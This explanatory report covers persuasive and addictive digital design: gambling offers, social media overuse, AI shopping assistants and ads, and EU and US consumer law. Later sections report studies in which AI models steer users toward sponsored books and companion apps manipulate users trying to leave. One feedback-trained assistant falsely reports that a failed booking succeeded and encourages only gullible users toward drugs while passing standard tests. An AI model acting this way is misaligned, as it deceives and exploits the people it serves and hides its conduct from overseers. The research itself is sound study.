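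Even so, this experiment is better evidence than what came before it. A systematic review, *What is the impact of sports‐related gambling advertising on gambling behaviour*, found that people harmed by gambling were more likely to say that direct messages had led them to spend money they hadn't planned to. That could be because companies write more often to their heaviest customers. Random assignment makes this explanation much less likely for the experiment's result. The experiment also bears on the industry's usual defence, that companies send offers to win customers from each other. Participants opted out of messages from all their betting companies at once, so if the offers had only moved bets between companies, total betting should not have changed.

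The experiment tested direct marketing as a whole, not personalisation. Opting out stopped newsletters sent to every customer as well as any free bets that software had timed for one person. Naman Jawaid, a former gambler quoted in the University of Bristol's *Study shows bombarding gamblers with offers greatly increases betting and gambling harm*, says that when he had gone a few days without betting, the company would tempt him back with a free bet. His account shows that timed offers can reach someone at a bad time, but not how much of the 39 per cent they explain. Measuring that would require an experiment that sent everyone the same number of offers but personalised them for only half the people.

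### How much scrolling do people want to be stopped from doing?

Bettors can add up what they have staked, but people who regret an evening on their phones have lost only time, and it is hard to say how much of it they would rather have spent elsewhere. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) approached this problem by offering people a way to limit their own use, since someone who is content with how much they use an app has no reason to want a limit.

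In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed software on their phones that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They then tested two treatments, each on a randomly chosen group:

- **A bonus.** For three weeks, people earned $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use. It fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that.
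- **Limits.** People could set a daily limit for each app, which took effect the next day and in most cases could not be lifted on the spot. Nobody paid them to do so, but 78 per cent set limits that actually constrained them and kept them to the end. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks.

The bonus shows that use is partly a habit, since using the apps less for a while made it easier to keep using them less. The limits show that people planned to use the apps less than they otherwise would have. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks, although a person with perfect self-control would pay nothing for them. Participants also underestimated their future use by about 4 per cent, even just after being reminded of their recent use.

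Allcott and colleagues conclude that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day. That is more than twice the 22-minute reduction they observed with limits, because it includes a modelled estimate of how habit adds to the problem over time. In the model, scrolling too long today makes people want to scroll more tomorrow. If each minute of excess use eventually led to about half a minute more, that half minute to another quarter, and so on, 22 minutes would grow to 44. But if habits work this way, the effect of the limits should also have grown during the 12 weeks, and it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some motivation. The 31 per cent estimate therefore depends on the model being right as well as on the experiment, which measured a 16 per cent reduction.

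Either figure could be too high or too low today. The study took place early in the pandemic, its participants had chosen to join a study of phone use, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, which a menu buried in a phone's settings does not do. On the other hand, the estimate rose when the researchers adjusted the sample to resemble the American population more closely. Short videos have also become far more common since 2020, as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) point out in *Digital addiction*, a policy paper on the same experiment.

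That paper estimates that self-control problems cost each user $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across the United States. The bonus for using the apps less improved a measure of well-being only slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better. It had no clear effect on happiness, anxiety or depression. People can use a product more than they mean to and still be glad it exists. Allcott and colleagues cite estimates that each large platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users, several times what overuse costs them. But those estimates depend on asking each person how much they would need to be paid to leave while everyone else stayed.

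### Why would people pay to close an app they use every day?

A student who leaves Instagram while all her friends stay on it may miss invitations, jokes and news. She might want a large payment to leave, even if she would prefer that nobody on campus used it. Bursztyn, Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth tested whether students were in this position. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, describe three questions that they put to American college students about TikTok or Instagram:

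1. How much would we have to pay you to deactivate your account for four weeks while everybody else keeps theirs?
2. How much would we have to pay you if we were asking all the other participating students at your university to deactivate theirs too?
3. Would you want all participating students, including you, to deactivate their accounts, and how much would you pay, or need to be paid, for that to happen?

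To encourage honest answers, the researchers told participants that a computer might pick them and draw a price at random. Anyone picked would get the deal only if the price was at least as high as the amount they had asked for. Telling the truth was the best strategy because participants could miss a payment they would have been happy with if they asked for too much, or leave for less than staying was worth to them if they asked for too little.

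In the latest figures, from *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), the average TikTok user wanted to be paid $55 to leave the platform on their own, and the average Instagram user wanted $47. These amounts fell to $39 and $37 if others were being asked to leave too. TikTok users were willing to pay an average of $24 for everyone to leave together, and Instagram users $6.

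The first and third answers seem to contradict each other, but they use different comparisons. The first compares staying with being the only one to leave. The third compares staying with a campus where nobody uses the app. If we count that last situation as zero, the average answers imply the following values for four weeks:

| Situation | TikTok user | Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on campus uses the app | $0 | $0 |
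| The user stays, and so does everyone else | −$24 | −$6 |
| The user leaves alone | −$79 | −$53 |

A user is $55 better off staying on TikTok than leaving while others stay, so the user stays. An economist who looked only at that choice would record a consumer surplus of $55, although the average user is $24 worse off than if everyone had left. This can happen even when users have self-control and understand their choices. Bursztyn and colleagues call it a product market trap. The trap also gives a company a reason to make leaving more unpleasant, which raises the measured value of its product without improving it. *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026), a UNSW Business School article, argues on the same basis that platforms can keep users without addicting them.

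People who didn't use the apps were even keener to see them go, and 83 per cent of them would have paid something for the campus to leave TikTok. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who wanted a shutdown why they stayed, fear of missing out was the most common main reason, given by 40 per cent for TikTok and 76 per cent for Instagram. As a check on the method, they also asked about map apps, which people use for themselves, and only 5 per cent said they would prefer a world without those.

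The evidence for a trap is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, where the average is only $6 and fewer than half of users (46 per cent) put a negative value on the app's presence on campus. Even for TikTok, 60 per cent of users would be better off if everyone left, by the payment measure, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. Some may have wanted a month's break with their classmates without wanting TikTok to disappear. Others may have disapproved of how their classmates spent their time.

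The third question also carried a weaker financial incentive than the first. The shared deactivation would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and participants put the chance of this at about 45 per cent for Instagram. According to the trial's registry entry, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, 2025), the lottery picked people to deactivate individually. Many students had also declined to take part. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users were willing to give their account names, and some of those who refused said they didn't want to be off the app while their friends were on it. The students who refused may include those who are most trapped or those who enjoy the apps most.

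Much larger studies seem to point the other way. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025) surveyed 19,923 American users of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X, and found that people valued a month's access at between $78 for X and $101 for Facebook. They conclude that each platform produces between $53 billion and $215 billion of consumer surplus a year in the United States. But this answers the first of the three questions, because each person decided whether to leave while everybody else stayed. People might value access highly because they love a platform, or because they dread being the only one without it. The study therefore confirms that individuals want a lot of money to leave, but it doesn't show whether users as a group gain.

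It does cover far more kinds of people than American college students. A LinkedIn user looking for work has little reason to want the site to close, and Aral and colleagues found that job seekers valued it more than others did. Bursztyn and colleagues call for research on the general population. Until somebody asks a broad sample the third question, there is good evidence of the trap only among students.

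### Is "addiction" the right word?

A trapped student might give up Instagram without difficulty if her friends did too, so calling her an addict would be misleading. Some object to using the word for social media at all. When the European Commission proposed rules on "addictive design" in 2026, the technology think tank ITIF (2026) called the category made up. Its head of European tech, Patrick Grady, argued that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that nobody can diagnose it, and that no clinical evidence shows that the features in question cause it. He added that if "addictive" means leading to "compulsive" or "excessive" use, it might also apply to books and television.

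ITIF is right about the diagnosis. American psychiatrists' diagnostic manual includes gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but not social media addiction, as Allcott and colleagues acknowledge. The World Health Organization does recognise a gaming disorder. Questionnaires can also make addiction seem nearly universal. In the 2020 experiment, 84 per cent of participants reported at least one sign of "moderate addiction" often or always, and one of the signs was checking their phone as soon as they woke up.

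However, Allcott and colleagues use "addiction" in an economic sense, to mean a habit combined with a self-control problem, and both can be measured without a clinical diagnosis. Their experiment recorded how long people used their apps, how much less they used them when they could set limits in advance, and what they would pay to set those limits. These results don't depend on whether the behaviour is called addiction. People can also regret a purchase or how they spent an evening without being ill, just as they can owe too much on a credit card without having a compulsive shopping disorder.

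This also suggests an answer to the point about books. Allcott and colleagues distinguish merely engaging features from addictive ones, which people use in the moment but would choose in advance to do without. Both kinds increase use. Most people who stay up late with a novel would not pay for a lock on the next one, so by this test the novel is merely engaging. If a reader did want the lock, the novel would count as a problem for that reader, which seems right.

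ITIF's objection is stronger for particular features. Allcott and colleagues randomised payments and limits, not automatic play or endless scrolling, so their experiment can't show which designs cause the unwanted use. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret* (2024) offers some evidence. It combined surveys with 34,000 screenshots from people's phones and found that people felt more regret after looking at comment threads or content an algorithm had chosen, and less after messaging someone or searching for something. On more than 60 per cent of the occasions when people opened social media to communicate, they ended up browsing. But people may turn to the feed when they are already bored or putting off work, and regret the time for that reason.

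"Addiction" fits gambling best, because gambling disorder is a recognised condition and many of the people receiving offers already have serious problems. It is too strong a word for someone who scrolls ten minutes longer than they meant to, and it doesn't describe someone who stays only because their friends do. For most cases outside gambling, "unwanted use" is more accurate and is still a reason for concern.

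### Vulnerable people and vulnerable moments

Consumer protection has traditionally treated vulnerability as a lasting characteristic of certain groups, such as children or people with a mental illness. This view is still useful. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Review of Online Choice Architecture and Vulnerability* (2024) says that consumers in vulnerable circumstances are more likely to be harmed by subscription traps and pressure selling. But most people are temporarily vulnerable at some point, for example when they are tired, grieving, drunk or short of money.

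The same message can have different effects on the same person at different times. Rockloff and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which gamblers described offers as attractive while they were happily betting, but as aggressive and harmful once they were trying to stop. *Direct Marketing Experiences Among Individuals With Current and Lifetime Gambling Disorder* found that people's experience of the messages was closely connected to how they saw their gambling problem at the time. In *Before You Scroll Again*, which followed 21 people, mostly students, for a week, participants regretted social media sessions more at night and when they had just been using a work app. The study is small, but the pattern makes sense because scrolling at those times replaces sleep or an unfinished task.

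Some of these moments are very short. *Before You Scroll Again* describes an experiment in which an app made 280 people wait briefly before opening another app and let them change their minds. Over six weeks, they opened those apps 57 per cent less often. Many of them evidently didn't want to go on after a few seconds' thought.

Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*, argue that digital vulnerability results from how companies design their services, which can detect or create people's weaknesses. The OECD's *Consumer vulnerability in the digital age* (2023) concludes that most, and perhaps all, consumers may be vulnerable online. This corrects the idea that only certain kinds of people need protection, but if everyone is vulnerable all the time, the word no longer helps a company or regulator decide whom to protect first. A post on the legal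 blog Transformative Private Law notes that even a narrower approach, which looks at the circumstances of each type of transaction, makes the law more complex and less certain. It seems better to ask who is vulnerable to a given offer, and when.

Averages hide differences between people. In the 2020 experiment, self-control problems accounted for an average of 48 minutes of use a day, but for less than 10 minutes among 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes among 13 per cent. A warning aimed at the average user would annoy the first group and do too little for the second. In the betting experiment, the published averages seem to leave out the highest and lowest tenth of answers. This keeps extreme values from distorting the comparison, but may also exclude the people who lost most. The published models also do not show whether the offers did more harm to people who already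 had a gambling problem.

Splitting customers into groups doesn't reveal the harm when the vulnerability is temporary. Suppose a betting company sends each customer one offer a day for 30 days. On 28 of those days the offer makes no difference. On the other two, the customer has had a bad evening and the offer leads them to lose an extra £30 each time. The average loss is £2 per offer, which looks modest. If everyone has two such evenings a month, the average is the same regardless of sex, age or income, so even a careful comparison of these groups would find nothing wrong.

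Software that predicts uplift for each customer at each moment could find those two evenings and might then stop sending the other 28 offers, since they earn nothing. The company would send 93 per cent fewer messages but take just as much money from each customer, who might well be pleased to hear from it less.

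## What changes when an AI assistant makes the offer?

An AI assistant can write a message for a particular customer and change its argument if they hesitate, whereas software that finds a customer's two bad evenings still has to send a message that somebody wrote in advance.

A ranked list of desk chairs puts one above another without giving a reason. An assistant gives reasons, and it can respond if the shopper objects to the price. It may have a record of earlier chats in which the shopper mentioned a bad back or a recent divorce. It can bring up chairs when the shopper asks about something else, and it may be able to complete the purchase. A good human adviser does most of these things too, and several of the philosophical accounts treat giving people reasons as the opposite of manipulating them. But the shopper can't tell from a persuasive paragraph about one chair which others the assistant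 passed over, or why.

### Adverts and shopping in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By October they were available in 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers had used them and 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Adults on the free version or the low-cost Go plan see the adverts.

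OpenAI chooses adverts by matching them to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past responses to adverts, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model works out what the user wants over several turns before an auction decides which advert appears. Someone planning a dinner may therefore get an offer for a meal kit, which is a proactive offer even though the user started the conversation.

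OpenAI promises that adverts "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". It labels them, keeps them apart from the answer and gives advertisers only totals such as views and clicks. It doesn't place adverts near subjects such as mental health or politics, or show them to users it believes are under 18. People can turn off personalisation, and users of the free version can opt out of adverts if they accept fewer messages a day. The company also tries to keep adverts out of conversations in which the user is emotionally vulnerable, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Its software has to recognise vulnerability to do this, and a less scrupulous company could use the same ability to show people adverts when they are vulnerable.

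Two newer features go further. In September, OpenAI started testing Sponsored Agents. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) explains that a user who clicks on an advert can start a separate, labelled conversation with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. In November, OpenAI launched a wallet that lets its agents pay for things, at first only for American subscribers to its Pro plan. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase. According to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026), users currently review the items and the total before approving, but OpenAI expects people to delegate more over time.

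Other AI companies had taken different positions on adverts as of February 2026, according to *Ads Are Coming to ChatGPT. What Does That Mean for Users?* (Rumage, 2026). Google showed adverts in its AI search tools but had no plans for them in its Gemini assistant, and Anthropic had ruled them out.

Many retailers also run their own assistants. Walmart says that customers who use its assistant, Sparky, spend 35 per cent more per order than the average customer (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*). That doesn't show that Sparky raised their spending, since people with a large or complicated order have more reason to ask for help. Outside assistants still account for less than 1 per cent of retailers' web traffic.

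### Who pays the assistant?

An adviser has a conflict of interest when a third party pays for the advice and the payment depends on what the customer does. Instant Checkout, OpenAI's first attempt at sales inside ChatGPT, charged merchants a 4 per cent fee. OpenAI retired it in March 2026 because few people used it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT*. For the two equally suitable chairs described earlier, the fee would be £7.20 on the £180 chair and £4.80 on the £120 one. An assistant designed to maximise fees would recommend the £180 chair, so the customer would spend an extra £60 and the assistant's owner would earn an extra £2.40. The fee created this incentive whether or not OpenAI acted on it.

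Advertising creates a weaker incentive to slant any one answer, as long as the company keeps ads separate from answers. It still rewards the company for longer conversations and for topics that attract advertisers. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, or about 80 cents a year for each weekly user. At that level the company would be foolish to risk its users' trust for a little more revenue, but the temptation will grow as advertising revenue does.

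When customers pay for an assistant by subscription, no advertiser is involved. The company still wants them to renew, and the assistant can encourage that by being useful or by flattering them.

### An experiment with sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what happens when a sponsor's interest influences the advice. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some participants used a search page, and the rest chatted with one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored".

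| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with a model told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with a model told to promote them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

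The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, which is the main reason the scores are so low.

Choosing at random would have produced a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time, so chatting made little difference by itself. The large effect came from telling the model to persuade. All five models were about equally persuasive. They praised the sponsored books, linked them to what the participant had said, and either warned about the other books or described them flatly. Outright false claims were rare. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had played down the alternatives, although the experiment didn't randomise these tactics.

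This may be why the labels did so little. A reader who sees a "Sponsored" label on one book has reason to doubt the praise for it, but can't tell that the assistant was lukewarm about another book for the same reason. The labels may have helped somewhat. The margins of error allow for anything from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of one, and the researchers tested the labels two weeks after the unlabelled version, on a separate group of recruits. More than half of the people who had been warned still chose a sponsored book.

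The experiment shows how easily an assistant can redirect a choice, but it is weaker evidence of harm. Participants could keep their book or swap it for $1, and the share who kept it, between 30 and 39 per cent, didn't differ clearly between the groups. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models had created real conviction. But it also means that most people preferred a dollar to a book with an average price of $7.40, so they may have been easy to sway because they didn't much care which book they got. The sponsored books were also picked at random from the closest matches to each request, so someone who switched to one usually got a book that suited them about as well. A company that promoted whatever earned it the most would do more damage. Once participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the three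 groups where the model had tried to persuade them, and by only about one point in the search group.

OpenAI's ordinary adverts are more like the neutral placement in the second row, provided the assistant's answers really are independent of them. Sponsored Agents are closer to the fourth row, since a labelled agent makes the case for a product. But their users have chosen to talk to a particular business, so they have a better idea of whose interests the agent serves than someone who asks a general assistant for advice.

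### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Companion apps offer users an artificial friend or partner, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, by De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), examines how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers had a language model play the user, chat briefly with a companion and say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. In the five commercial apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of replies to the goodbye used what the study classed as emotional manipulation, from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, gave no such replies.

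The definition is broad enough to include replies like "You're leaving already?", which a friend might also say and which made up about a third of these replies. Without that category, the average would still be at least 25 per cent. The audit can't show whether the companies asked for such replies or the models learned them in training.

The researchers then tested the replies on 1,161 people. Each person chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and could then stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 others read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

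| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

People who stayed weren't enjoying themselves more. The promise of "one more thing" kept them talking by making them curious, while the more forceful replies made people angry enough to answer back. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, the user repeated that they wanted to leave. Many users were replying simply to be polite.

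The increase in engagement, which De Freitas and colleagues describe as up to 14-fold, amounts to about 80 seconds and three or four short messages. Participants were saying goodbye because the researchers had told them to, so they may not have needed to leave. A lonely person who talks to a companion every night could lose much more time, or might be glad of the company.

The last column matters most for the argument that reputation protects customers. Only crude replies made people want to quit the app. The promise of "one more thing" kept people longest without making them more inclined to quit, although they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. A company that tested all six replies for how long they kept people would choose this one, and its customers would give it little reason to reconsider.

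### Learning whom to manipulate

A company that trains its assistant on users' approval might end up with a manipulative assistant without ever asking for one. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed how this can happen in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They took a small language model that its makers had trained to be safe, let it talk to simulated users, trained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and repeated the process several times.

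In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip but the tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. When a second model was used to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying and instead learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This is harder to detect because a thoughtful adviser might ask the same question.

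In another setting, users told the assistant about temptations such as drugs. Only 2 per cent would reward it for encouraging them to give in, and the background descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the assistant. The trained model encouraged these users and gave the other 98 per cent sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found nothing wrong with the model. Adding conventional safety data did little to stop the behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data.

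This is the conversational equivalent of targeting by uplift, since the model learns in training to use a tactic only on the people it works on. It also didn't require the long planning horizons that can lead a recommender to change people's tastes, because these conversations lasted only one or two exchanges.

The researchers simulated the users and decided which of them would reward bad advice. The largest model they tested, with 27 billion parameters, was far smaller than today's leading assistants. In later experiments on sponsored books and companion apps, real people often followed slanted recommendations or replied when an app pressed them to stay after they said goodbye. But the researchers in those experiments had either chosen the manipulative messages in advance from real apps' replies or told the model to persuade. The results therefore don't show how often training on real users'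 feedback produces such behaviour without instruction.

### What can an assistant do for the buyer?

An assistant that works for the buyer could counter many of the problems described so far. It can read the whole row of films or all 30,000 dining chairs without tiring, and a countdown clock doesn't pressure it. It can look for complaints from people who have owned a product for a year, which might reveal a fault that stays hidden for the first six months. Salvi and colleagues add that a conversation can help people who have only a vague idea of what they want to work it out. In their trial, people who chatted were more satisfied with the experience than those who searched, but no more confident that the book would suit them.

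Buyers can also partly protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) followed up an experiment in which most of 23 language models, given a mild hint about sponsorship in their instructions, had recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Ten freely available models did so 46.9 per cent of the time on average. The figure fell to 1 per cent when the user's request included a sentence or so asking for a neutral comparison table first. A table puts the two prices side by side, which makes the more expensive flight hard to justify. However, the buyer has to know to ask, and a table would help less with products whose main differences are hard to quantify. A seller could also give its assistant much firmer instructions than a hint.

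Today's shopping agents make many mistakes. In autumn 2026 the payments company Visa sent 22 of them on 15 shopping trips each, to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Wahba reports that only 57 per cent of the trips ended in a purchase or suggestion that suited the shopper. The others often failed because the agent had misunderstood what the shopper wanted or hadn't asked the right question. Visa hopes to process payments by such agents, so it had no obvious reason to make them look bad.

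Some shops also block outside AI agents. Amazon does, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). Retailers can have good reasons to be cautious, such as the risk of fraud. But if a shop allows only its own assistant, customers can get advice there only from the seller.

Most consumers don't yet want AI to make purchase decisions for them. When Gartner (2026) asked 322 Americans in January, no more than 11 per cent would allow it for any type of product, even cheap ones such as household supplies. More would let AI narrow their choices, at 31 per cent for household supplies and 28 per cent for personal electronics. In a separate survey of 846 people, 62 per cent of those who had used AI for a recent purchase said that information from it had turned out to be a waste of time. Gartner therefore advises marketers to offer research tools rather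 than fully automatic shopping. The January sample was small, and few people at that time had any experience of an AI agent that could make payments.

The preference is reasonable, since a person who makes the final choice can reject an absurd option. But making the final choice protects less against steering, because the assistant can steer while it narrows the options. Everyone in the book experiment made their own final choice. A customer who approves a chair purchase with a fingerprint sees that chair and its price, but not the better chair that the assistant left out.

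## Where does the law draw the line?

The law generally lets a shop or its assistant recommend whichever product earns the shop the most. It does not let a company interfere too much with the customer's ability to decide, though European and American laws define "too much" differently.

### The tests already in force

The European Union's main law on selling to consumers is the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)* of 2005. It has specific rules against misleading and aggressive selling, and a general test for everything else. Under the general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of the care expected of an honest trader and is likely to "materially distort" people's economic behaviour. Material distortion means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.

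The part of that definition about decisions customers would not otherwise have made is very close to uplift. If a betting company's tests show that late-night free bets bring in extra deposits, the company has counted such decisions. But an honest reminder about dishwasher tablets has uplift too, so a regulator must also prove that the company impaired its customers' judgement.

Regulators normally consider a practice's effect on an average consumer, someone reasonably well informed and careful. This standard works less well for personalised messages, because software can pick out the few people on whom a message works. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive partly allows for this. If a company aims a practice at a particular group, regulators consider the effect on an average member of that group. Gamblers who have been losing for two hours could be such a group, provided the regulator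 can find out how the company chose them.

Three other laws set tests of their own:

| Law | Who must obey it | What it forbids | Must there be harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (EU) | Traders dealing with consumers | Careless practices that impair a decision and are likely to change it | No, a changed decision is enough |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 (EU) | Online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks | Interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair free and informed decisions | No |
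| AI Act, Article 5 (EU) | Companies that supply or use AI systems | Materially distorting behaviour by subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting certain vulnerabilities | Yes, significant harm must occur or be reasonably likely |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, deception (US) | Most businesses | Misleading reasonable people about something that matters to their choice | No |
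| Federal Trade Commission Act, unfairness (US) | Most businesses | Injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh | Yes, substantial injury must occur or be likely |

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which looks like the broadest of these rules, excludes practices that the 2005 directive or data protection law already covers, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. Most tricks for getting people to buy something therefore fall under the 2005 directive instead. Article 25 also doesn't apply to a shop that sells only its own goods, since that isn't a platform.

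The AI Act's requirement of significant harm rules out many everyday complaints. A companion app that keeps someone talking for another 80 seconds is unlikely to meet it, though doing so every evening for months might. The Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Being heavily in debt could qualify, but having a bad evening does not. A regulator who objected to the late-night free bet would therefore probably have to argue that the offer was a manipulative technique.

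In the United States, whether a practice is legal depends largely on whether people could reasonably have avoided the harm. Anyone can close a video app, which makes an endless feed easier to defend than a subscription the customer doesn't know about. That defence is weaker if people misjudge how long they will stay, as participants did in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment. But benefits also count, and for a popular platform they may far exceed the harm from overuse.

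European data protection law governs the personal data behind all these practices. It also requires companies to tell people about automated decisions, but according to *Digital Regulation*, a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, this duty applies only when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It is therefore unlikely to cover the order in which a page lists chairs.

### Amazon, Meta, Google and TikTok

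The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, accused Amazon of enrolling millions of people in its Prime subscription without proper consent and making it hard to cancel. Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. Subscription traps are among the easier cases to bring because a customer's unintended payment is a loss that appears on a bank statement.

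Lost time and damaged health are harder to attribute to a design. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and Google in a case brought by a young woman who said Instagram and YouTube had harmed her. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so her case concerned how the companies had designed their products. Such a verdict can be appealed and does not bind juries in similar cases. It also rests on personal injury law, so it doesn't settle what counts as an unfair commercial practice.

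In February 2026, the European Commission made a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breached the Digital Services Act. It objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. The finding concerned the duty of very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, rather than the ban on manipulative interfaces in Article 25. A company can reply to a preliminary finding before the Commission makes a final decision. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was also examining addictive design at Snapchat.

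### A proposal to replace the 2005 directive

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would cover many of these practices more explicitly. It would repeal the 2005 directive, carry over its substance and add rules on matters such as dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. As of the next day, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had yet to take positions on it, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. If they adopt it as drafted, it will apply 12 months after entering into force.

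The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act also covers offline selling, despite its name. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, suggest that "Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation" would be more accurate.

The change from a directive to a regulation matters for enforcement. Each member state has to turn a directive into national law, and there are now 27 versions of this one. A regulation applies directly, which would allow the Commission to pursue large cross-border cases itself and impose fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. When national authorities handle cross-border cases, the maximum fine is at least 4 per cent of the company's turnover in the countries concerned. If a company earned €100 billion worldwide and €5 billion in those countries, the Commission could fine it up to €6 billion,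 while a national authority with a 4 per cent limit could fine it up to €200 million.

Article 10 would forbid traders to run an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but the rule would apply to every trader with an online interface. The proposal also lists ten dark patterns that would always be illegal, including false claims that stock is low, pre-ticked extras, fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The Commission could add to this list without a new law. Sibony and colleagues welcome that power but think it should extend to the list of banned offline practices.

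Technology companies argue that new rules are unnecessary. Peters (2026) made this argument on behalf of the industry association CCIA in *Upcoming Digital Fairness Act Risks Duplicating Existing EU Rules, New Explainer Warns*, three weeks before the proposal appeared. Apple, Google and TikTok had said much the same in the public consultation, according to *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, a commentary from the Brussels think tank EPC.

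They are partly right. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) advises the digital rights group EDRi, which campaigned for stronger rules, but she accepts in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that existing consumer law often prohibits these tricks already. She argues that the tricks spread anyway because regulators have had to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) likewise argue that the scope and enforcement of the Digital Services Act are too limited to prevent harmful design.

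This is a good argument for the list of ten. A regulator could act against a false low-stock warning by showing that the shop had plenty of stock, without proving that the warning impaired anyone's judgement. It is a weaker argument for the general ban, since regulators and courts would still have to work out what counts as manipulation. The general ban would mainly help by covering ordinary online shops, which Article 25 leaves out.

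### Adverts and prices aimed at one person

Article 12 would ban adverts based on profiling in two situations. One is when the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor. The other is when the profiling uses especially sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation. These rules largely extend existing bans from online platforms to other traders. (Stanciuc describes the second ban as covering only harmful uses of sensitive data, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's more detailed account of the article mentions no such condition.)

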